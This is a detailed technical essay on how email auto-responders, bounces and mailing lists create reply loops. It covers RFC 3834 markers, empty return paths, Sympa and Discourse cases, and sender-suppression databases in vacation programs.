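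The draft changes only the registry's descriptions, not what any program has to do, and the IETF had not approved it. But Gondwana wants to complete the registry partly so that systems that sign headers know which fields other servers may add on the way, because signing those would break the signature. If such a system left every trace field unsigned, including Auto-Submitted, a server on the route could add or remove the marker without detection.

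### When one responder obeys and the other doesn't

A responder that follows RFC 3834 marks its own replies and checks incoming mail for the marker. The result for Ana and Ben depends on which of these each of their responders does. In each row below, Ana writes to Ben by hand while both responders are on, and neither responder has any other protection against loops.

| Ben's responder | Ana's responder | Automatic replies |
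|---|---|---|
| marks and checks | marks and checks | 1 |
| marks and checks | checks only | 1 |
| marks and checks | marks only | 2 |
| marks and checks | neither | no limit |
| marks only | marks only | no limit |
| checks only | checks only | no limit |

If both responders mark their replies and check incoming mail for the mark, Ben's sends one marked notice and Ana's doesn't reply. If Ana's responder marks its replies but doesn't check, it answers the notice, and Ben's responder then detects the mark on that answer and doesn't reply.

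The most important case is the fourth row, where Ben's responder does everything that RFC 3834 asks, but Ana's ignores his marker and sends unmarked answers. His responder treats those answers as personal mail because it can't detect that they are automatic. A loop between two responders stops only if at least one checks for the marker and the other marks its answers.

The marker can also stop the loop between Ana's vacation responder and the help desk that answers her notices with new tickets. If the help desk software marks its acknowledgement and her responder checks for the marker, she gets one acknowledgement and the staff get one ticket. If her responder marks its notices but doesn't check incoming mail, the help desk software has to check for the marker. It can still file a marked notice under Ana's existing ticket without replying, since the rule forbids only an automatic answer.

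On the mailing list, a single bad responder does more damage. Suppose a sixth subscriber posts a question and five vacation responders answer to the whole list:

- If all five mark and check, the list gets five notices and no more.
- If one of them marks but doesn't check, it also answers the other four notices, which makes nine messages in total.
- If that one neither marks nor checks, the other four answer each of its messages, and it answers each of theirs. The number of messages quadruples every two rounds, an average gain of 2, and the sixth round has 128 messages.

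Without any marking or checking, the sixth round would have 5,120 messages. So when four out of five responders follow the rules, there are far fewer messages, but they don't stop. This assumes that the list software keeps the marker when it sends out a message, as Palme asked in his drafts.

### Microsoft's header and the unofficial ones

Microsoft has its own header, X-Auto-Response-Suppress. According to *How to detect automatically generated emails* (2018), Exchange and Outlook use it, and many newsletters set it too. With the value "DR", the sender asks recipients' software not to send delivery reports; with "AutoReply", not to send automatic replies other than out-of-office notices; and with "All", not to send any automatic response. "AutoReply" would not stop Ana's vacation responder, because it sends out-of-office notices. "All" would, and so would "OOF", which covers only out-of-office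 notices.

Auto-Submitted describes how a message was produced, while Microsoft's header lets the sender request that automatic replies not be sent. A person who writes to 5,000 customers can use it to prevent vacation notices without falsely labeling the letter "auto-generated". It is also useful when a program can't determine whether a person wrote the message it is sending. But the header is not an IETF standard, and a responder that follows only RFC 3834 will ignore it.

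Other programs use simpler markers of their own. X-Autoreply nearly always has the value "yes". X-Loop usually contains the address that should not receive the message again, although some programs write "yes" there too. Many automatic messages also have a Precedence field or the header fields of a mailing list. In the 2018 guide, each automatic reply carries Auto-Submitted, X-Auto-Response-Suppress and Precedence. Together they add a few dozen bytes, and the recipient's software needs to recognize only one of them.

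### How well programs recognise automatic mail

The 2018 guide is based on a detector that its author first wrote in 2015 and ran on about 100,000 emails from a personal archive and a company's. The author found that "some email systems do not use any" of the well-defined headers, so the detector also had to look for indirect signs, such as sender addresses beginning with "noreply", messages with an HTML version but no plain text, and traces of the software that built the message. One mail library leaves ".JavaMail." in the Message-ID. That string appeared in thousands of newsletters, order confirmations and similar messages, and in about five ordinary messages out of 50,000.

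The author says the detector has worked well for several years but gives no error rates, so we can't tell from the test what share of automatic mail has a proper marker. The two real archives did contain enough unmarked automatic mail to make guessing worthwhile. Wrong guesses do more harm for some responders than for others. If Ben's vacation responder mistakes a friend's HTML message for a newsletter, the friend misses a notice, but a help desk that makes the same mistake leaves a customer's complaint unacknowledged. The author also recommends limiting how often a responder writes to the same address, in case automatic mail goes undetected.

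Developers extend these tests one incident at a time, as in the case of Redmine, a program for tracking software bugs and other tasks. Redmine turns incoming emails into updates on an issue and sends notifications about updates. In January 2014, *Ignoring out of office emails* (Whittaker, 2014) reported that vacation replies were causing a loop, even though they contained the markers Precedence, X-Autoreply and "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied". A member of the Redmine team answered that this should not happen, because the program already ignored emails whose Auto-Submitted value began with "auto-". Another developer asked for a new test, but the bug report records no result, so it is unclear whether Redmine's check failed or something else was wrong with that installation.

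In November, Karel Pičman added a clearer case to the same report. The mail program Winmail was sending vacation replies with "X-Autoreply: yes" and a similar field of its own, but without Auto-Submitted or Microsoft's header. Redmine treated them as ordinary mail, which caused a notification loop. Pičman wrote a patch to recognise X-Autoreply, and the developers adopted it in December. The patch stopped that loop, but Redmine would still miss automatic replies from any program that marked them only with some other private field.

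Developers have also been slow to adopt the standard marker. rouilj (2020) changed Roundup, another issue tracker, to treat mail with any Auto-Submitted value except "no" like bulk mail, 16 years after RFC 3834 was published.

### The 244,276 messages at a Discourse forum

A program can recognise automatic mail correctly and still keep a loop going. Discourse is forum software that lets members post by email. In Discourse's *Better support for Auto-Submitted*, a user who looked after a forum reported that the forum's inbox held 244,276 emails.

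The forum was largely answering itself, because it used the same address as its contact address, as the sender of its notifications and as its main incoming address. When Discourse found an automatic message in the inbox, it sensibly refused to post it, but then sent a rejection notice explaining that it couldn't accept automatically generated mail. Notices sent to the forum's own address came back to the inbox, where Discourse recognised them as automatic, rejected them and sent more notices.

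The log also listed many rejections addressed to the postmaster of a Microsoft mail server. The user didn't know how that server had become involved, so some of the 244,276 messages may have come from an exchange between two machines. But the mail from Discourse to Discourse is enough to explain a loop.

The marker worked, and Discourse recognised its own notices as automatic, but it mistakenly answered them, which RFC 3834 advises against. One developer wanted to drop such messages silently, and another proposed to stop replying to them. Others objected that people would no longer learn why their posts had failed. The eventual fix kept the notices but added two checks. Discourse would no longer answer a bounced rejection with another rejection, and it would add a private header to each notice and check incoming mail for it.

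Like Bernstein's Delivered-To line, the private header lets a program recognise a message it has handled before, without depending on anyone else's software. It works for a forum that writes to itself, because the notice comes back with its header intact. It wouldn't work against Ana's vacation responder, which writes a new header for each answer. Discourse had also added a warning for administrators who used the same address for everything, but the warning didn't catch forums already set up that way.

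### Forgery and the cost of being honest

Nothing forces a program to use the marker truthfully, or at all, so anyone who wants to start a loop can leave it out or write "no". Forged senders are a more common problem. In *Autresponse Standards*, Templeton describes how spammers put other people's addresses on their mail, so responders answer people who never wrote to them. The marker can't prevent this, since the spam that triggers the answer is unmarked. But if the answers are marked, the victims' software can recognise and discard them.

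Templeton wants a single universal mark for automatic replies and suggests extending Auto-Submitted to show what kind of reply a message is, such as an error, a warning or a challenge. Moore had said on the ietf-822 mailing list in October 2003 that the field should not become a general-purpose label for messages. More types would help people sort their mail, but a responder doesn't need them to determine whether to stay silent.

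The marker can also keep honest senders' mail from being delivered. Review Board, a code review tool, made it optional because some mailing lists filtered out messages that had it, according to Review Board's *Make "Auto-Submitted: auto-generated" header optional with a settings flag* (2014). BuddyPress's developers, who make an add-on for WordPress sites, declined a request to add the marker, partly because they feared delivery problems. A sender that leaves it out avoids this risk, but others share the nuisance of extra vacation notices and the occasional loop.

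### Who wrote the message?

Even a program designed to label its mail truthfully may be unable to tell whether a person wrote the message it is sending. The developers of Django, a Python framework for building websites, disagreed about how to handle this problem. In April 2024, Bengfort (2024), in *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default*, proposed that Django label all outgoing mail "auto-generated" unless the site's developer chose otherwise. Bengfort argued that the vast majority of mail from Django sites was automatic.

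Bengfort's proposal had some precedent. A commenter on it searched GitHub, a large public collection of code, and found 11,400 results that mentioned both the field and the value. These included the social network software Mastodon and the bug tracker Bugzilla, but a few came from people trying to remove the header.

Mike Edmunds, who maintains software that connects Django to commercial email services, raised two objections in June. The first was that most of these services restrict the headers customers may use. Some silently remove a header they don't allow, and others reject the whole message, so the change would have stopped many sites from sending mail.

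His second objection was that Django can't tell who wrote a message. If a member of staff answers a customer through a help desk built with Django, a program sends the email but a person wrote it, and RFC 3834 forbids labelling such a message "auto-generated". The label could also stop the customer's vacation notice, which the staff may well want to receive. Palme's drafts also support Edmunds. When somebody fills in a web form and the site mails it to a fixed address, the drafts count the message as a person's, with the field either set to "no" or left out. Such contact forms are common, and Bengfort's default would have mislabelled their messages.

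The developers closed the proposal on 28 June 2024 without adopting it. Bengfort accepted this provided that sites could still add the header and the documentation explained how. The decision probably increased the risk of loops very little. An "auto-generated" label on a site's newsletters would have prevented some pointless vacation notices, but a loop requires a program that answers those notices, and its answers should be labelled "auto-replied". Edmunds pointed out that only the application can determine when to use that value, and that django-helpdesk, a help desk program built on Django, already sets it on its automatic responses.

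## Return addresses and mailing lists

A marker works only if the receiving program checks for it. The return path depends less on such a check, because it is the address where the program should send its reply. If the return path is empty, or belongs to a mailbox that sends no replies, the exchange stops.

### The two halves of the rule

The first half of the rule covers the replies a responder sends. Moore recommends giving them a return path that makes loops unlikely. The responder can leave the return path empty, since it has no use for delivery reports and an automatic reply rarely needs an answer. Alternatively, it can use an address reserved for this purpose, where no program replies to incoming mail.

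The second half covers the mail a responder receives. A responder MUST NOT reply to an empty address, which is a stricter rule than the SHOULD NOT for marked mail. It may also skip addresses that usually belong to programs, such as MAILER-DAEMON or those beginning with "owner-" or ending with "-request". Moore's example of a vacation program also doesn't answer messages that lack a Return-Path line.

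Suppose Ana writes to Ben while both are away. Ana's responder ignores markers, keeps no record of whom it has answered, and puts her own address in the return path of its notices. Ben's responder has no protection except its choice of return path. The table shows how many automatic replies the two responders send.

| Return path on Ben's notice | Ana's responder answers the return path | Ana's responder answers the From address |
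|---|---|---|
| Ben's own address | no limit | no limit |
| a mailbox that nothing answers | 2 | no limit |
| empty | 1 | no limit, unless it checks for an empty return path |

In the middle column, Ben's responder can end the exchange by itself. If its return path is empty, Ana's responder has no address to write to. If the return path is a reserved mailbox, Ana's responder sends one notice there and gets no reply. A marker did not protect Ben from a responder that neither marked its replies nor checked for marks. But the return path helps only if Ana's responder uses it. Ben's notice still has his real address in the From field so that Ana can write back by hand, and a program that replies to that address will keep the loop going.

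### Why bounces don't answer bounces

The rule is strictest for bounces. The 2008 version of Klensin's specification requires every bounce to have an empty return path and forbids servers to send a failure notice to an empty return path. Suppose Ana's mail program wrongly lists her address as anna@example.com, and she writes to a colleague of Ben's who has left the company. The bounce goes to the wrong address, and if it can't be delivered there, its empty return path prevents a second bounce.

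1. Ben's server accepts the message, finds no mailbox for the colleague, and sends a bounce to anna@example.com.
2. Ana's server accepts the bounce and finds no mailbox for "anna".
3. The bounce has an empty return path, so Ana's server sends nothing.

If the bounce had come from mailer@example.org, and that mailbox didn't exist either, Ana's server would have bounced the bounce and Ben's server would have bounced the result. The gain would have been 1. Since each bounce is a new message, no hop count would have reached its limit.

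The idea dates from RFC 821, the SMTP specification of 1982, which described an empty return path as "one way to prevent loops in error reporting". Microsoft's *Non-Delivery Reports Generated with &lt;&gt; (Blank or Null) Reverse Path* quotes that passage to explain to administrators why Exchange's bounces appeared to have no sender. Later standards made the empty return path a requirement. RFC 3464, which defines the format of delivery reports, specifies that they MUST use one, as quoted in Microsoft's *the problem of backscatter part 5 a bit more on rfc 3464*.

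Read receipts, which tell a sender that somebody has opened a message, must also have an empty return path, but not every program complies. In the bug report *MDN*, pdousa pointed out that version 0.9 of the mail program Thunderbird, from 2004, filled in the return path. The report was still open some 20 years later. The fault probably causes few loops, because a server that can't deliver the receipt sends back a bounce with an empty return path.

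The rule also means that a failed bounce can't be returned to anyone, although it may be the only evidence of a misconfigured address. Some sites forward failed bounces to the postmaster, the person in charge of the mail server. D. J. Bernstein's qmail does this with failed bounces, which it calls double bounces. It gives them the return path `<#@[]>`, which RFC 821 doesn't allow as a sender, so a double bounce can't go out to other servers as ordinary mail. A mailing list can still produce many double bounces. If it has 20 dead addresses, and its errors go to a second list with three, each post to the first list produces 20 × 3 = 60.

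A server on the route can also remove the protection by filling in the empty return path. Bernstein knew of mail programs that rewrote `<>` as `<@host>`, where `host` is a machine's name, so qmail discards any message addressed to either form at local delivery. Klensin advises automated mail programs not to replace an empty return path with a real address when they forward a message.

### Choosing where to send a reply

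A message can contain four addresses that a responder could reply to: Reply-To, From, Sender and the return path. Moore argues that a personal or group responder should use only the return path, because replies to any of the others can go to the wrong place.

- **Reply-To** contains the address at which the author expects answers from people who have read the message. It may be the address of a whole mailing list. A person can see that a vacation notice doesn't belong there, but a responder doesn't know enough about the people involved, so it may send a useless message to everybody and contribute to a loop.
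- **From** can contain several addresses, whereas an automatic reply should go to only one. People also use the field in too many ways for a program to be sure that an automatic reply is welcome there.
- **Sender** identifies whoever sent the message, perhaps an assistant writing for a manager. The address doesn't have to accept replies.

The return path exists to receive delivery reports and other automatic messages. If the Return-Path line is missing, the server that delivered the message is faulty. Moore would rather have the administrator fix the server than have the responder guess an address, because such guesses have caused problems.

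A service responder may also reply to the From address, or to an address given in the request, if the service's specification defines exactly when. It should not send its response to the Reply-To address. If a responder expects an answer to its own message, it can put its own address, or another responder's, in that message's Reply-To field, but it then has to prevent loops some other way.

Programmers haven't always agreed with Moore. Under Bernstein's 1997 scheme, vacation programs answer the return path, but other repliers try Reply-To first, then From, and use the return path only if both are missing. To prevent loops, those repliers rely on the Delivered-To lines they copy into their answers. On the Exim users' mailing list, a participant named Eli saw the sense in both From and the return path, but leaned towards the return path because it was easier and somewhat safer. A replier that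 used it would skip bounces without needing a special test for them.

### Forged return paths

A return path can be false. According to Klensin, even "fairly casual users" can create a message that appears to come from somebody else. If a spammer puts Carla's address in the return path of 100,000 messages, and 2% of them reach a vacation responder or a dead mailbox, Carla gets 2,000 notices about mail she never sent. Mail administrators call these notices backscatter.

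Backscatter is a burst of mail that usually doesn't become a loop. If the 2,000 notices have empty return paths, Carla's own responder doesn't answer them, and the exchange ends there. Sending the notices to the From address instead wouldn't prevent backscatter, because spammers can forge that address too.

To limit the damage, Moore recommends that a service responder not send more than a few kilobytes to an address, or subscribe it to a mailing list, without good reason to believe that the address's owner made the request. Otherwise someone could fill Carla's mailbox by sending a one-line request for a large file in her name. Personal responders may limit their answers to known correspondents. Moore concedes that such measures can't entirely prevent attacks on a responder that doesn't require authentication.

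Servers can also check whether a return path is genuine before they send a bounce. Klensin's 2008 text permits this and mentions SPF and DKIM, two technologies for authenticating senders, but doesn't recommend a method. It advises servers not to send bounces about hostile mail unless they are confident the bounces will be useful. But it calls dropping mail silently "extremely dangerous", because senders expect a message either to arrive or to come back.

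### Servers that refuse mail with an empty return path

Some servers distrust mail with an empty return path because spammers use it too. LISTSERV, a program that manages mailing lists, sends its administrative mail this way. *Can "MAIL FROM:&lt;&gt;" on admin mail be changed?*, published by LISTSERV's maker, L-Soft, reports that some internet providers had started to block such mail. L-Soft refused to change the program, arguing that blocking this mail violates the standard and that clever spammers had already found ways around the block. A provider that blocks all such mail also stops genuine bounces, so its customers may never learn that a message they sent has failed.

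The refusal can also come from the service that sends a company's mail. *SES SMTP rejects bounce messages from Exim* describes an Exim server that sent its mail through SES, Amazon's email service. In February 2023, SES refused a bounce with the error "501 Invalid MAIL FROM address provided". The server's administrator correctly pointed out that the standard calls for an empty return path in a bounce.

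L-Soft mentions only "some" providers, and the SES report covers one customer, so neither shows how often servers refuse this mail. They do show that an administrator can't count on every server accepting it, even when it is a proper bounce.

The case for accepting an empty return path is weaker when the message is a vacation notice. In an argument among network operators, Herrin (2011) called the empty return path a standard way to mark a bounce report. Valdis Kletnieks replied that it is also used for read receipts and reports of successful delivery. Herrin agreed but maintained that the empty return path was not meant for other mail that programs generate. L-Soft takes the broader view that it suits any automatic message that another program must not answer.

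The standards disagree slightly too. Klensin writes that a message SHOULD have a real return path unless a standard requires an empty one. Moore allows an empty return path on an automatic reply but doesn't require it, so a vacation program that uses one departs from Klensin's advice. Preventing loops seems a good enough reason to do so, since a SHOULD allows exceptions. A developer who wants to follow both documents can use the reserved mailbox instead, though this produces a few extra messages that nobody reads.

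### Keeping vacation replies off a list

A mailing list turns one message into many, so a reply that goes to the wrong address does more damage there. Take the list with five vacationing subscribers, and let Carla be the sixth subscriber, who asks a question. Her message might reach the others with these lines in its header:

```
Return-Path: <gardening-errors@lists.example.org>
From: Carla <carla@example.net>
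To: gardening@lists.example.org
List-Id: Gardening <gardening.lists.example.org>
List-Post: <mailto:gardening@lists.example.org>
Precedence: bulk
X-Loop: gardening@lists.example.org
```

The first defence is to change the return path. A list MUST replace the author's return path with the address of whoever administers the list, and leave the From field alone (Klensin, 2008). Gellens (2010) notes in *Mailing Lists and Internationalized Email Addresses* that this address is usually separate from the one for posting, so that automatic messages don't end up on the list. Levine and Gellens (2012) point out in *Mailing Lists and Non-ASCII Addresses* that the list software can often do something useful with mail sent to the separate address, whereas the author of a post usually has no control over the list.

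A simple alias also copies a message to several people, but it keeps the author's return path. If "gardening" were an alias, Carla would get all five notices herself.

Some lists put their own posting address in Reply-To. Gellens says they do this to control where replies go, despite a history of problems. If responders answer Reply-To, the list's return path doesn't help, and all five notices would go to the whole list, with a gain of 4.

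The remaining defences are meant to stop responders from answering at all. The List headers, such as List-Id and List-Post, identify a message as list mail. List-Id stays the same even if the list moves to another machine, which makes it convenient for filters. Moore says a responder may ignore any message with one of these fields.

The Precedence header field is an older convention. A list may set it to "list", "bulk" or "junk", and many vacation programs don't answer messages with those values. But the field was never standardized, and programs interpret it in different ways. Moore therefore recommends no general behavior for it, although his example of a vacation program ignores mail with any of the three values. He also lets responders put the field on their own replies, to discourage responses from older programs that don't recognize the Auto-Submitted header.

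The addressed-to-me test doesn't need any special header. A vacation program looks for its owner's address in To, Cc or a similar field, and doesn't reply if the address is missing. Carla's message is addressed to gardening@lists.example.org, so Ben's responder doesn't find his address and doesn't reply. In the Exim discussion, Warner thought this test would prevent automatic replies to virtually all mailing lists and a lot of spam. Stuart (2004), in *RFC3834*, told network operators that they could now cite the standard, published that month, to subscribers whose responders answered list mail.

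The test has two drawbacks. A person with several addresses must give them all to the responder, or it won't answer mail sent to the missing ones. It also won't answer most people who Bcc Ben, since his address usually doesn't appear in the message he receives. Moore considers this acceptable, perhaps because people rarely use Bcc, and says the test has worked well in practice.

It can also let list mail through. If Carla writes to the list and copies Ben, the message he gets from the list has his address in the Cc field, so his responder may answer it. The reply should still go to the list's error mailbox if his responder uses the return path.

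### Command addresses that answer responders

Many lists have a second address for commands such as "help" or "subscribe". A program answers the mail sent there, so the command address is a service responder and can get into a loop with a vacation program. Subscribers don't see this loop because the messages go only between the two programs. The 2001 loop between Mailman and Outlook was of this kind.

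Newcastle University's *Mail loop detection* describes the same sequence happening with Sympa, another mailing-list program, when a user's home-made vacation program answers Sympa's reports about commands.

A vacation notice isn't a valid command, so Sympa's reports would mostly be error messages. Moore recommends that service responders not answer extremely malformed requests, partly to avoid answering spam. A command address that followed this advice would ignore many vacation notices, even unmarked ones, but a person who mistypes a command may get no explanation.

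Loops can also start from valid commands. In *loop prevention only on some commands?* (2007), Adam Bernstein (not the author of qmail) describes a Sympa server he ran that increasingly got into endless loops with other servers, often other list servers, through commands such as "lists" and "help". He had set Sympa's loop detection to a low threshold of 10 commands an hour, which caught some loops but not these. He said anyone could reproduce the fault by repeatedly sending "help" to the command address, because Sympa answered every time, whatever the threshold. "Help" can sustain a loop as well as any other command, though exempting it from the limit was perhaps an understandable choice.

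Nine years later, Matthew Caron (2016), in *Question on Looping (possible bug)?*, raised the possibility of a loop involving only one program. Somebody sends the command address a message with that same address forged in From. If Sympa replies to the From address, it sends mail to itself, much as the Discourse forum did. An empty return path wouldn't prevent this unless Sympa also checked for one. Sympa could instead refuse any command that appears to come from its own address, since it never needs to send itself commands.

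### Lists subscribed to each other

The third loop occurs when lists A and B are members of each other, and it needs no responder. Because it is a forwarding loop, the message keeps its header, so a list can add a header line to recognise the message if it returns.

Sympa uses the X-Loop field to detect loops. It puts the list's name in the field on every message it distributes, and refuses a message that comes back with the same name. qmail's Delivered-To line works the same way, and both methods fail if another program erases the line. According to Von Rospach (2003), in *X-Loop*, the field began as a convention among users of procmail, a mail filter for Unix, whose filter rules used it to recognise messages they had already handled. Von Rospach was answering Barry Warsaw of the Mailman project, who had never heard of the field and said that Mailman didn't use it.

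Sympa also records the Message-IDs of posts and won't send a post with the same Message-ID to the same list twice. List A could therefore still detect a returning post by its Message-ID if list B erased the X-Loop line, or by finding its own name in X-Loop if B wrote a new Message-ID.

Serge Aumont (2010), in *Misfunction of German webmail provider WEB.DE FreeMail*, searched three months of his server's logs and found 812 messages that Sympa had stopped because of X-Loop, or about nine a day. He was answering an administrator who couldn't remember ever having seen a loop, and he blamed some of the 812 on people who had apparently subscribed lists to each other. The check may have prevented fewer than 812 loops, because X-Loop also stops harmless mail. Newcastle University, for example, warns its users not to forward a message from a list back to the same list, because Sympa silently discards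 it and the user is "left wondering" where it went.

Other false alarms are harder to explain. Peck (2010), in *what kicks off "ignoring message which would cause a loop"*, describes a college vice-president who wrote to three lists at once, for faculty, staff and students. Sympa delivered the message to two of the lists but refused it for the third as a potential loop. It did the same when she tried again about 20 minutes later. Peck found nothing unusual in the message or the logs. A header marking the message as automatic would presumably have stopped all three copies, so the cause was probably specific to the third list.

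When an administrator wants one list to include the members of another, Newcastle University recommends setting up a superlist and sublists. This avoids the loop that can occur when each list is a member of the other.

### Sympa's checks on the vacation case

Sympa combines several of these defences. The table lists the checks that Newcastle University describes, with one addition. *Message which cause a loop... What is this?* (Polkinghorne, 2010) quotes code from Sympa 6.0.3 that ignores any message with an Auto-Submitted value other than "no", or with either of two markers from X.400 mail systems.

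| Sympa's check | Vacation reply to the list | Command address and responder | Two lists subscribed to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "Precedence: bulk" to list mail | stops it if the responder honours the field | no effect on command reports unless they have the field too | no effect |
| Refuses mail from robots and mail marked as automatic | stops it if the reply is recognisable | stops it if the reply is recognisable | no effect on a person's post |
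| X-Loop | no effect, since a reply has a new header | no effect | stops it unless the other list erases the line |
| Memory of Message-IDs | no effect, since a reply has a new one | no effect | stops it unless the other list changes the ID |
| Check on command reports | no effect | stops some loops | no effect |

Suppose Carla now posts her question to a Sympa list where five subscribers have vacation responders turned on. Any responder that replies will send its notice to the whole list. The header "Precedence: bulk" stops every responder that honours it from replying, so if all five do, the list receives no notices.

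Suppose instead that Ana has a home-made responder that ignores Precedence and doesn't mark its replies. Her notice arrives at the list with her own name in From, so it doesn't look like a robot's. It contains no Sympa command or X-Loop line, and its Message-ID is new to Sympa. It passes every check, so Sympa distributes it.

But Sympa adds "Precedence: bulk" to that notice too, so the other four responders ignore it. If Ana doesn't get copies of her own posts, the chain ends after one notice. If she does, her responder answers its own notice, the gain is 1, and every subscriber gets a copy of each new notice.

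More generally, when *k* of the responders ignore Precedence and aren't recognisable as automatic, the gain is *k* − 1 if the list doesn't send subscribers copies of their own posts, and *k* if it does. Sympa's checks would reduce the gain from 4 to 0 if only one of the five misbehaved, but two would be enough to keep the loop going indefinitely. X-Loop and the memory of Message-IDs can't stop such a loop. Newcastle University suggests that subscribers who are unsure about their vacation program set their subscription to "nomail" while they are away, so that the list sends them nothing to answer.

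### Why Exchange 2010 turned automatic replies off

Microsoft chose a simpler protection for mail between organisations. In Exchange 2010, an administrator can set rules for mail to each outside domain. A default entry covers every domain without its own rules, and it has automatic replies turned off. Microsoft explains in a support note that this is because of the risk of a reply loop, which could affect both organisations and even make their mail unavailable.

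Turning automatic replies off guarantees that their gain is zero, however badly the other organisation's software behaves. But this is a problem for a company that wants to acknowledge customers' mail, because its customers could be at any domain.

Microsoft says that Exchange has no guaranteed way to prevent the loop once an administrator allows the replies, but suggests two ways to reduce the risk. Administrators can allow automatic replies only to particular domains, instead of changing the default for everybody. They can also add a rule that puts "Precedence: bulk" on mail from the mailbox that sends the replies. According to Microsoft, that mail will then also carry "X-Auto-Response-Suppress: All", which other Exchange servers recognise, while most other systems recognise "Precedence: bulk".

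The note's sample header contains the Microsoft field but no Precedence line, so an administrator who relies on this method should check a message after it has left the server. Microsoft expects most mail systems to understand the headers because they "follow the SMTP standards", but neither header is part of those standards. A responder that ignores both headers could still start a loop with any domain for which the administrator has turned on automatic replies.

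## Answering each sender only once

By default, Exchange 2010 prevents loops with other organisations by sending them no automatic replies. Sender suppression is a milder rule, under which the responder answers a sender once, records the address, and sends it no further replies for a set period. The rule doesn't depend on the other program marking its mail, checking for markers or choosing the right address to reply to.

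Sender suppression also spares people from repeated notices. Pfeiffer (2007), in *Good vacation mailers*, asked readers of an online Linux magazine which vacation program caused the least trouble. One reader complained about getting a second, third and fourth notice from people who were answering his mail while on vacation. Pfeiffer thought one reply per sender per vacation was "more than sufficient".

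### What the vacation program records

The Unix program "vacation", which Eric Allman wrote in 1983, keeps a small database in its owner's home directory. In the version published as OpenBSD's *vacation.c*, each entry consists of a sender's address and the time of the last reply to it. Uphoff (1999), in *vaclook*, describes a tool that lists these entries. Ana's might look like this:

```
ana@example.com: Sat Nov 20 00:39:51 1999
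```

If an incoming message passes the program's other tests, such as those for automatic mail and mailing lists, the record decides whether it gets a reply:

1. The program takes the sender's address from the Return-Path line, or from a similar line that Unix mail systems put at the top of a message.
2. It looks for that address in the database. If the last reply to it was less than seven days ago, the program stops.
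3. Otherwise it writes the address and the current time to the database, replacing any older entry.
4. It sends the notice.

The program records the sender (step 3) before it sends the notice (step 4), so a fault is more likely to cause too few replies than too many. If Ben switches the program on but forgets to write his notice, the program records Ana as answered and then fails to send her anything. If it sent the notice first and crashed before recording her, her next message would get a second notice.

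Messages that get no reply don't change the entry, so the seven days run from the last notice. If Ana writes every morning, she gets a notice on the first day and another on the eighth. The address must match exactly, including capitals, so "Ana@example.com" and "ana@example.com" count as different senders.

Owners can change the period, but a setting of 0 has opposite meanings in different versions. In OpenBSD's program, and according to Sendmail's *vacation.1*, it means that a sender never gets more than one reply. In NetBSD's *vacation(1)*, it means that every message gets a reply, which the manual calls "quite dangerous" because it allows loops. Copying the setting from OpenBSD to NetBSD would therefore remove the limit on replies.

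### Which sender and which notice

Many mail servers let users write filters in a language called Sieve. *Sieve Email Filtering* (Showalter and Freed, 2008), published as RFC 5230, added a vacation command. The command records both the sender's address and which notice that sender has received.

Suppose Ben's filter sends one notice to people who write about invoices and another to everyone else. Ana writes about an invoice on Monday and about lunch on Tuesday. The standard requires that she get both notices, because the second contains new information. If Ben wants her to get only one, he can give both notices the same name, called a handle, and the server will treat them as one.

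Without a handle, the server compares the wording and settings of the notices. It can do this by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the notice and the sender's address. This could fail if the notice copied the subject of the incoming message. Every acknowledgement from a help desk has a new ticket number in its subject, so every reply would be worded differently and count as a new notice. Showalter and Freed therefore require the server to compare notices before it fills in such details.

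A loop can run slightly longer when a filter has several notices. If Ben's filter has three, one sender can get up to three replies in each period.

### Seven days and other periods

Moore recommends that the same sender receive an absence notice at most once every several days, with seven days as the default. Showalter and Freed chose the same default, unless a site's minimum is longer, and they normally allow no interval shorter than one day.

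Some current services use other periods. The table covers the two Unix programs and the Sieve software described in Dovecot's *Pigeonhole Sieve*. It also draws on Google's *Send an automatic reply when you're out of office*, Fastmail's *Set up auto-reply or vacation response*, Microsoft's *Understanding and troubleshooting Out of Office (OOF) replies*, SureSupport's *Setting up an Autoresponder/Vacation message*, and help pages from the hosting companies Infomaniak and Exact Hosting.

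| Responder | When the same sender can get another reply |
|---|---|
| vacation (OpenBSD, Sendmail) | after 7 days by default |
| Sieve (Dovecot) | after 7 days by default |
| Infomaniak | after 7 days |
| Gmail (Google) | after 4 days, or after the owner edits the notice |
| Fastmail | after 3 days |
| Exact Hosting | after 1 day by default |
| SureSupport | up to 5 replies in 3 hours by default |
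| Exchange Online (Microsoft) | after the owner edits the notice or turns it off and on again |

If messages in a loop take seconds to arrive, a period of one day stops the loop as well as a period of seven. Either way, the responder doesn't send a second reply, so the other program has nothing more to answer.

### Two vacations with no markers

Suppose Ana and Ben both have responders that keep a record of the senders they have answered but don't mark their replies or check for markers. Each responder sends its notices from its owner's address and uses that address as the return path. Ana writes to Ben by hand on Monday at 9:00.

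1. Ben's responder finds no entry for Ana. It records her address and sends a notice.
2. Ana's responder finds no entry for Ben. It records his address and sends a notice.
3. Ben's responder finds Ana's address, recorded a few seconds ago, and sends nothing.

With sender suppression, the exchange ends after one automatic reply from each side. A marker would have ended it after the first reply.

Now suppose only one responder keeps a record:

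| Who keeps a record | Ben's replies | Ana's replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| only Ben's responder | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| only Ana's responder | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| neither | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The Auto-Submitted header couldn't protect Ben in the second row because Ana's responder doesn't mark its replies. If Ben's responder keeps a record of the addresses it has answered, it only needs to check whether Ana's is among them.

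### Why one responder is enough

The same argument works for longer circles, which continue only if every program in them sends a message on each trip round. If one program answers each address only once, it can send no more replies than there are addresses writing to it.

Suppose Ana's company forwards her mail to a help desk, which sends an acknowledgement to the From address of each message it receives. Ana writes to Ben, and his responder replies to her. The company forwards that reply to the help desk, which sends Ben an acknowledgement. His responder hasn't answered the help desk before, so it replies. The help desk acknowledges that reply too, but now Ben's responder finds the help desk's address in its record and stops, having sent one reply to each address.

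On a mailing list, the limit is higher. Suppose Carla posts a question and five vacation responders reply to the whole list. If each responder records authors' addresses, it answers Carla once and each of the other four responders once. The list gets 5 notices in the first round, 20 in the second and none in the third. Without a record, the third round would have 80. If the responders record the list's return path instead, they treat all posts to the list as coming from one sender, and the list gets five notices in total.

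If Ben's is the only responder on the list that keeps a record, it sends no more than five notices, which ends every loop that passes through it. The other four continue to answer one another with a gain of 3, because Ben's responder can't break a loop it isn't part of.

### Dropping a reply or delaying it

A limit of "one reply an hour" could mean that a responder drops any reply over the limit, which reliably ends a fast loop. It could also mean that the responder saves the reply and sends it when the hour is up, which may let the loop continue.

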